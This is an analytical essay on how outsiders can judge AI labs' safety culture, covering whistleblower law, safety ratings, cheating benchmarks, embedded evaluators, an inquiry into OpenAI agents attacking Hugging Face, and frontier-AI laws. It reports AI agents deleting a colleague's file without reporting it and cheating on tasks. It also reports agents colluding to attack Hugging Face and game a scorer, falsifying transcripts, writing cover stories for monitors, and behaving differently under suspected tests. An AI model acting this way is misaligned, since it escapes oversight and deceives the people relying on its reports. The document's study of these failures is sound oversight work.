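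The list of recipients leaves out journalists and private safety groups. After the OpenAI dismissals, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations and thought there probably shouldn't be one (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). He took no position on whether OpenAI had acted rightly. A law that protected every disclosure to a private group would let employees choose who received a lab's secrets. But OpenAI had invited METR in, and Korbak's job was to speak to it. Lawmakers could protect only disclosures to evaluators that the lab has already approved.

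The three might still have a claim if they had also reported serious dangers internally. Under SB 53, they would have to show that the report contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a high standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons.

The labs' own policies differ mainly in who receives a report. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, published in October 2024, offers an anonymous hotline and forbids retaliation against people who report in good faith. Its Preparedness Framework lets any employee use the same process to report suspected breaches. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lets staff report concerns without going through the officer who interprets it, which is valuable when that officer may be involved in the problem. Google's public code of conduct also bans retaliation, but it covers the whole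 company and doesn't identify which council can hold back a DeepMind model.

These channels are poorly suited to stopping a launch. SB 53 requires large developers to offer anonymous reporting, to send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and to brief officers and directors on reports at least quarterly. A tester who found a problem during a one-week test like GPT-4o's could easily get the first update after the model's release. The law protects the tester's job but doesn't suspend the release during the investigation.

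### Doubts inside Anthropic and OpenAI

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 24, 2026, describes internal debates at both companies, based on more than two dozen sources. It reports that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. The sources described models that were difficult or impossible to control in tests, and some that hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models.

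Employees who knew about the models also told Axios that they feared executives would put profit before safety, and several thought their executives no longer grasped how severe the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and said it had already delayed pretraining to improve security.

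The article is good evidence that serious doubts exist inside both labs, but it doesn't reliably show how many employees share them. Its two dozen sources are few compared with the thousands of people the two companies employ, some of them worked elsewhere, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. The article can't have caused Anthropic's pretraining delay, because the company's spokesperson was already citing the delay in reply to Axios, though internal pressure may have contributed to it.

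Some people in the debate want to keep the most powerful models inside the companies. This would prevent a public release, but the labs could still use the models, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so from inside OpenAI. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

### How to interpret resignations and silence

A public resignation can mean that a lab's culture is bad, or that its staff feel free to speak. Suppose two invented labs, Hazel and Rowan, each have four public resignations over safety in a year. At Hazel, 80 employees are seriously worried, but most are afraid and only 5% of them leave and say why. At Rowan, only eight are worried, and half of them do so:

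$$80 \times 0.05 = 8 \times 0.5 = 4$$

Hazel has ten times as many worried people as the other lab, but an outsider who counted resignations would see no difference between them. A third lab might have no resignations because nobody is worried, or because it has frightened everyone into silence. Some former OpenAI employees stayed silent for contractual reasons until 2024.

A specific complaint, such as Leike's about computing power, is more informative than a general warning because others can confirm or refute it. Current employees who criticise their company under their own names probably trust it more than those who speak only anonymously, though a source may also want anonymity because the information is secret.

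A few cases suggest that OpenAI is much more likely to act on an objection when a senior person can back it with a failed test than when a junior employee asks for the time or monitoring that might produce one. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024 and the flattering update in 2025 despite complaints or doubts from testers, and it reportedly put its schedule ahead of the monitoring that two employees wanted in 2026. But it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra when the head of safety could point to poor results on an alignment test.

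## What published documents and ratings show outsiders

Outsiders can read a lab's frontier safety framework and system cards and see when it releases a model. They rarely see the options its executives rejected or the models it never announced. If a lab abandons a dangerous model, it gets no credit for restraint, because nobody outside knows the model existed. If executives overrule the safety staff, that usually stays private unless somebody talks. The public knows that OpenAI tested GPT-4o in a single week only because people familiar with the matter told a newspaper.

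A lab that publishes little may have poor practices, or may have good ones that it doesn't describe. The Future of Life Institute, which grades the labs, acknowledges that the two are hard to tell apart because companies control what they disclose.

### How far a delay should change an outsider's mind

Suppose an outsider knows nothing about an invented lab, Maple, and thinks it equally likely to be safety-first or capability-first. Suppose also that when tests turn up something troubling, safety-first labs delay the model in 60% of cases and capability-first labs in 30%. Maple then announces a troubling result and a delay. Under Bayes' rule, the outsider should multiply the original odds by the ratio of those two probabilities:

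$$\frac{1}{1} \times \frac{0.60}{0.30} = \frac{2}{1}$$

Odds of 2 to 1 mean a 67% probability that Maple is safety-first. A second, independent delay doubles the odds again, to 4 to 1, or 80%. Other observations change the outsider's belief much less:

| What the outsider sees | Chance of this at a safety-first lab | Chance at a capability-first lab | Belief that Maple is safety-first |
|---|---|---|---|
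| One delay over a troubling result | 60% | 30% | Rises from 50% to 67% |
| A second, independent delay | 60% | 30% | Rises from 67% to 80% |
| A second delay with the same cause as the first | 90% | 75% | Rises from 67% to 71% |
| A delay that the government ordered | 99% | 98% | Stays at about 50% |
| A delay that may have had a commercial cause | 60% | 50% | Rises from 50% to 55% |
| A punctual release, with test results unknown | 88% | 94% | Falls from 50% to 48% |

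The government ordered the suspension that delayed Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI's pauses in July and September 2026 come closer to being two delays with the same cause, because both came after its agents had exceeded their instructions.

The fifth row is based on the assumption that some capability-first labs blame safety concerns for a delay when the product is unfinished. Google could have done so in 2026, when it postponed a flagship Gemini model that lagged behind its rivals.

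The last row assumes that one model in five has troubling results and that labs delay only those models. A safety-first lab then releases on time in $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 88\%$ of cases, and a capability-first lab in 94%. Even ten on-time releases in a row would lower the outsider's belief that the lab is safety-first only to 34%. Outsiders learn slowly because most of what they see is ordinary releases.

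Nobody knows the real percentages, but the calculation is useful because it makes the outsider ask how likely a capability-first lab would have been to do the same thing.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades nine companies in its index. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas from system cards, research papers, test scores and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai replied.

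Seven outside reviewers then gave letter grades in the areas they knew about, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each area, and then averaged the areas:

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
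| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- |
| **Overall** | **C+** | **C** | **C** |

Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01 on a scale where an A is worth 4 points. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, so slightly higher marks from a few reviewers would have given it the same grade as Anthropic.

The existential safety grades measure how well a company has prepared for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. A D means a weak strategy, with vague or incomplete plans for controlling such AI. The reviewers found no explicit strategy at any of the three labs. They ranked these labs above the other six mainly because of their safety research and support for outside researchers. By the institute's count, Anthropic had published 46 relevant pieces of safety research since 2023, Google DeepMind 40 and OpenAI 28.

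Three of the four indicators behind the governance grades concern whistleblowing, and the fourth concerns the company's legal structure and mandate. Anthropic's B for governance is therefore only weak evidence about whether anyone there could stop a release.

In a survey, the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies whether outsiders had finished testing a model's dangerous abilities before staff across the company began using it. Meta said yes. OpenAI said the outside tests finished only after broad internal use, as it had said in the previous survey. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not answer. The institute then advised OpenAI, but not the other two, to assess the risks of internal use beforehand. OpenAI's answer drew criticism that the other two avoided by not answering, though their practice may be no better.

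Google DeepMind's answer to another question shows how a multiple-choice answer can mislead. The company said it had modified Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests, and chose the option stating that its documentation described all such changes. But in a comment beside that answer, it wrote that the changes were very minor and that the model card had not mentioned them. It added that its full safety reports, such as the one for an earlier model, gave more detail. The reviewers' evidence sheet included the option but not the comment, although the reviewers also received the survey answers.

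An accurate description can also mislead, because readers may not notice what it leaves out. The evidence on OpenAI included the company's account of a system that monitored all its standard internal coding agents. A month after the institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face from a test that the company was not monitoring.

The institute concedes that it can't verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also warns that by focusing on documented practices, it may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to measure.

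### The raters' own values

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Those concerns affect what the index measures. One of the ten information-sharing indicators records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. Anthropic could hardly endorse this without giving up its strategy of building powerful AI carefully. Another indicator records whether a company answered the institute's own survey.

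Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the approach penalises companies that publish their models' weights. It said that its customers can add whatever safety controls they need, and that models anyone can examine are a check on a handful of companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone else. This is a disagreement about values, since an index that gave more weight to the risks of concentrated power would probably score open models higher. It doesn't explain all of Mistral's result, because Mistral could have published a safety framework as well as its weights.

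Readers who don't share the institute's priorities can still use the evidence and the separate grades. The overall grade is less useful to them because it weights existential safety and current harms equally, and people disagree about which matters more.

### Scoring the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI first published in December 2025, examines a much narrower body of evidence. The researchers scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% for exemplary treatment. The researchers published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so readers can see the basis for each one.

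Anthropic scored 34% overall, OpenAI 33% and Google DeepMind 20%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would reach only 54%. The scores don't measure how close a company is to being safe, and they are low partly because the researchers compared a young industry with practices that other industries developed over decades.

The researchers also scored "risk culture", based only on the wording of each framework. Nvidia received 75% because it described making risk awareness part of engineers' daily work, interviewing engineering teams about early warning signs and holding regular safety drills. xAI received 50%, partly for saying that it might survey employees about future developments in AI. Anthropic also received 50%, for its mandatory security training. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less.

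A separate score covered the tone set by a company's leaders. xAI received 50% after writing that it "seriously considers safety and security", among similar statements, while Google DeepMind received 10%. Yet the reviewers for the Future of Life Institute later found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. In Schein's terms, the score measured espoused values. A written promise to run safety drills, for example, doesn't show how staff behave under pressure, which a company can learn by running them.

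Anthropic's 50% score for tone depended partly on the pause commitment that it dropped in February 2026. The researchers scored an earlier version of the policy, so the 34% does not apply to the current one.

The researchers acknowledge that a lab with strong but undocumented practices will score too low, and one that makes detailed promises and breaks them will score too high. They also checked only for the presence of a commitment, not its quality. A lab could set a capability threshold too high to catch a dangerous model and still score well for having defined one.

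Companies can also learn what the raters want. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, which came third with 24%. Advisers recommend the practices they value, so G42 could have scored well without any favouritism. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five leading developers. One explanation the researchers offer is that such companies face less pressure to carry out what they write.

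A good framework is weak evidence of a safety-first culture. If 95% of safety-first labs and 85% of capability-first labs would publish one, an outsider who was 50% sure that a lab was safety-first should be only 53% sure after seeing its framework.

Outsiders can learn more from these documents by comparing successive versions. In February 2025, xAI's draft framework committed the company to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain emergencies, but the August version said only that the company "may" do so. The draft also contained thresholds for cyberattack capability. Grok 4 exceeded them in July, and the August version left them out. Google DeepMind's framework once named three councils that might approve a response plan, and a later version replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". Outsiders can see these changes without inside information, but explaining them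 is harder because a company may strengthen its internal rules while simplifying the public text. Anthropic did publish a long explanation when it dropped its promise to pause, which let critics respond to its reasons.

### Testing the models themselves

The safety-testing company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1, 2026, to measure how models behave. Its researchers write the tests and keep the questions private so that they stay out of training data. One set of tests measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a file of about nine gigabytes that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

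Gray Swan tested 20 models. These are some of the results, including figures from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
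| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI's model cheated less often than Anthropic's, although Anthropic had the higher grade in the index and a slightly higher score for its framework. But the 3.3-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 could come from a single scenario. Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that cheats every time in one scenario and never in the others scores 4%. Gemini 3.8 Flash, by contrast, must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25.

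An earlier test put the two companies in the opposite order. In July, the UK AI Security Institute reported how five models from OpenAI and Anthropic behaved on cybersecurity tasks with clear rules. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, OpenAI's three models cheated in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs, and Anthropic's two in 7.8% and 9.1%. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) adds that the models often did not admit to cheating when questioned afterwards.

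OpenAI may have fixed much of the problem between those models and GPT-6.2 Astra, which would be consistent with the first Astra model's clean result in OpenAI's own test based on the Hugging Face incident. The two sets of tests may also measure different behaviors, since breaking the rules of a hacking exercise differs from deleting a colleague's file.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the argument that cheating on small tasks is a warning about settings where more is at stake. InternetUA cites research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

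A low cheating rate is less informative about a lab's culture, because customers want reliable agents, which gives a capability-first lab a reason to reduce cheating too. Google DeepMind's results also vary too much for a single company culture to explain them. The cheating rates of its Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash models differ by a factor of almost eight.

Gray Swan has also worked for OpenAI, which said in its survey answers to the Future of Life Institute that Gray Swan had searched for ways around GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI said it offers payment to all its outside assessors, though some decline, and it did not list Gray Swan among those with no financial ties to the company. There is no sign that Gray Swan's work for OpenAI affected the results. But outsiders can't repeat the tests, because the questions are kept secret to keep them out of training data, so they have to trust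 Gray Swan instead of the lab.

### What ratings encourage labs to do

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions. If so, labs will probably make the easiest improvements first. A lab can raise its framework score in an afternoon by replacing "may" with "will", whereas reducing a model's cheating may take months of training. Where the law holds a company to its published framework, a firm promise carries some risk, so cautious lawyers have a reason to keep "may" and accept a lower score.

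Raters could reward empty promises less by giving more weight to whether a lab kept its earlier ones. In some cases, outsiders already have enough information to judge this. They could compare OpenAI's treatment of Astra with its written rule for Critical models, or the three-month wait for Google's full report on Gemini 2.5 Pro with Google's earlier promises about safety reports. Such a score would cover only promises specific enough to check, so raters would have to give vague ones no credit.

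## What inside evaluators and the law can check

Raters who rely on published documents have to trust a lab's own account of most of what happens inside it. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work in a lab's offices and see some of its private records. California and the European Union can now fine large developers that break their rules on catastrophic risk, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027.

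### How the evaluators get access

Outside testers used to examine a finished model shortly before its release, too late to catch dangers that arise earlier, such as the Hugging Face attack. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks also depend on a lab's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Evaluators can't check these procedures by testing the model alone.

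On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving "employee-like" access to a team from METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see that material and publish their conclusions instead. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) says the team's six members have company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team.

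Altman had promised in September that OpenAI would give evaluators similar access. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced narrower pilots with four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed them but concluded that they did not meet Altman's pledge. The terms vary a good deal:

| Lab and evaluator | Team and length | What the evaluator examines | Notable restriction |
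|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six people, ongoing | Anthropic's risk assessments and the evidence behind them | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Apollo can publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently |
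| OpenAI and METR | Two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then OpenAI's monitoring | The first assessment covers only that run |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | A team of interpretability researchers | The internal workings of models in training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

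Each lab chose its own evaluators. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that OpenAI must also approve the individual staff and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable, since every evaluator is another place from which a lab's secrets could be stolen. METR's *Updates* reports that, earlier in the year, attackers stole one of the keys METR uses to access public models.

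A lab that chooses its evaluators can also refuse one. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a British government institute. The UK AI Security Institute did later test a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2.

The restrictions on talking to staff are the most serious for assessing a lab's culture. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of OpenAI's four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators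 can ask to speak to other staff, that this kind of work has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. But an employee who thinks a launch is reckless is unlikely to say so if the company knows about the conversation.

Reliance on the labs' money is a smaller problem than it might seem, at least for METR and Transluce. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and workspace. METR is funded by donations and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, but it accepts free computing credits from the labs.

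METR depends more on the labs for access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, partly because METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR has nonetheless criticised Anthropic in public, for example over the staff survey for Claude Opus 4.6. Goodfire's position is more awkward, because OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work.

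### What redaction leaves

Anthropic can't veto METR's publications, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require METR to remove some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI's protocols also include disclosure periods, which can delay a report.

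METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. That is a good reason in a report about how quickly AI research is accelerating, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgement. METR was still able to publish its highest-level conclusions freely and list the kinds of important evidence it had to leave out.

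Even with redactions, an evaluator can tell the public something it would not otherwise learn. In August, Anthropic said in its public Risk Report that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was defensible, but only someone who had read both versions could have pointed out that it hid how close Anthropic thought it might be to its own threshold.

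### Whether an evaluator can stop anything

The announced terms don't let any evaluator block a model. The most direct way to delay a release is through OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can hold one back and will receive Transluce's complete findings, including those about internal-only models. Transluce can also bring the committee disputes about access. An evaluator could therefore help stop a release, but only by persuading the committee's directors to hold it back.

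Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work alongside staff at some banks. American regulators station examiners at the largest banks. A bank can't choose its examiners or withhold records from them, and it faces orders and fines if it ignores their findings. METR has no such authority, and Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR does have. METR does have the advantage that it can publish its findings, while bank examiners' findings are normally confidential. Legal power doesn't guarantee results. In its 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse, the Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but hadn't done enough to make the bank fix them quickly.

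Google DeepMind had announced no embedded team by early December 2026. The closest it has come is taking part in the exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought, along with private information about how it used and monitored AI. The companies approved which non-public details METR could disclose. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically. Periodic reviews disrupt a company less than a permanent team does, but they give evaluators fewer chances to find a problem that nobody thought to show them.

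### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI invited the most detailed outside investigation of a lab so far, which examined its agents' attack on Hugging Face. On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the attack, and METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had planned for them to spend two days on its premises. It invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps, for a total of six days. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits.

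At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. They could not tell from these how many other agents were involved. For their last visit, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, which it had found by searching for agents that had used the main unauthorised message board. The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files from that board, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

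They then tested whether the records were complete by taking 100 random messages and trying to find the agent that wrote each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. Outsiders can't run this kind of check when a lab publishes only a summary.

The inquiry found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, communicated through the board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks in ExploitGym, a hacking test whose creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be exploited in the intended way. The agents looked for a general way to fool the automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers, which was the usual explanation.

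The agents also expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. The investigators believed OpenAI hadn't implemented that check. Still, more than 7% of the transcripts contained faked commands, though as far as the investigators could tell, these were all small experiments.

The investigators called their work brief. They spent only a short time on site and agreed to a scope that left out earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's investigation and its planned fixes. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. The inquiry therefore revealed a lot about the agents but little about OpenAI's safety culture. For example, it did not examine why the company had left the test unmonitored after staff had reportedly warned about it.

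They also had far too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents. One of these analysis agents missed a large amount of data. Another failed to make clear that an attacking agent had acted maliciously when it used stolen credentials to submit code under an innocent description. The investigators saw no sign that Sol had lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

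Readers commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong criticised this use of Sol and objected that the investigators had no access to the research model behind the other 95% of the activity. One reader agreed that the limits were surprising but pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the investigators return. Those visits produced most of the transcripts, but OpenAI could have refused them.

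OpenAI could also redact non-public information. It allowed the investigators to publish thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, although their private report contained more than a hundred. They stood by their conclusions and wrote that they had disclosed any other important redactions. But they acknowledged that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction. Investigators with a legal right to the records would have less reason to worry about being invited.

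### What the law requires

The main laws mostly require labs to write down their safety procedures, follow them and report serious failures.

| Law | Main requirements for large developers | In force |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a frontier safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
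| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce the most serious risks from general-purpose models; report serious incidents | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |

California also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. The state's attorney general can therefore challenge some of a lab's public claims, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

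Large developers must also regularly send California a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries cover a stage that outsiders rarely see, but they are exempt from the state's public records law.

California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Most of its categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, and the Hugging Face attack caused none of these. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The attack might qualify, because the agents tried to falsify their transcripts and OpenAI was testing their ability to hack, not to deceive, but a company could plausibly argue that it doesn't.

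New York's shorter deadline gives officials a better chance of responding during an incident, but AI agents can act before either deadline passes. The attack on Hugging Face began on July 11 and was winding down the next day.

Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic already pays for a yearly outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. A legal requirement is harder to drop than a voluntary commitment, but how much an audit reveals will depend on the auditor's access and independence.

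The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. For a company with an annual turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation.

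A company can use the EU's code of practice to show that it complies with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. Its safety chapter asks companies to promote a "healthy risk culture", and it gives examples of what that involves:

- leaders communicate the company's safety framework clearly to staff;
- staff can challenge decisions about serious risks;
- people who assess risks have enough independence, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking;
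- anonymous surveys find that staff feel comfortable raising concerns and know how to do it;
- staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on their reports;
- the company tells staff about its whistleblower policy every year and does not retaliate against those who take concerns about serious risks to the authorities.

The survey and the record of how the company handled reports are the most useful of these, because they can contradict what executives say. They reveal more about what Schein calls a company's basic assumptions than a published list of values does. But a company that runs its own survey chooses the questions, and frightened employees may not believe their answers are anonymous.

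### Alleged breaches so far

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cyber capability. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards at that level against misbehaviour by the model itself, and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI denied any breach. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model could also work independently for long periods.

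No fine in the case is publicly known. The dispute shows how a company can benefit from writing its own rules loosely, because ambiguous promises are hard to enforce. OpenAI has since designated its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the document that applies under California law, so a similar complaint today would have to rely on different wording.

The first major European case may come soon. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both disclosed that their agents had broken into outside systems during tests. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research covers such testing.

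That argument is stronger for some agents than for others, because the exemption applies to work on models before they reach the market. About 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model, but the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. If the exemption covers the whole attack, European law barely regulates one of the most dangerous stages of a model's development.

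### What an audit can miss

An auditor can easily confirm that a safety report reached a lab's executives before a launch, but will find it much harder to tell whether they read it with an open mind or had already decided to release the model. Anthropic did survey its staff about Claude Opus 4.6, so an auditor using a checklist would have marked the survey as complete. METR found the survey's weaknesses only by looking at how Anthropic had worded the questions and followed up on the answers.

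An evaluator can look for signs of insincerity across a series of decisions. If a lab's advisers never recommend a delay, or executives always overrule them close to a launch date, the procedure is probably a formality. Drafts, rejected recommendations and internal messages would help show this, so Von Arx's complaint about Slack matters.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, doubts that the field is ready for "verifying" and "auditing". In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that labs seldom make claims precise enough to check. A financial auditor can apply agreed accounting rules, but an AI evaluator often has to decide what counts as good evidence. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself to be public so that other researchers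 can challenge it, but the redactions at Anthropic make that difficult.

The evidence is also getting worse in one respect, because models increasingly suspect they are being tested. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test can look much safer than it is. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

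Suppose an invented model misbehaves in 10% of tasks that it believes are real, but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, 1,000 test runs will produce only about

$$1000 \times (1 - 0.96) \times 0.10 = 4$$

cases of misbehaviour, compared with 100 in the same number of tasks that it believes are real. The institute's figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way, since a model can suspect a test and act no differently. But a low rate of misbehaviour in such tests can't rule it out.

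Embedded evaluators can partly get round this problem by studying what models did during training and ordinary work inside the lab. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) includes the question of whether models have tried to undermine their controls during internal deployment. The answer depends on the lab's monitoring, because evaluators can't study behaviour that wasn't recorded. A METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found a number of new vulnerabilities, according to results METR published in October. A METR employee had found several in Anthropic's monitoring and security systems that March.
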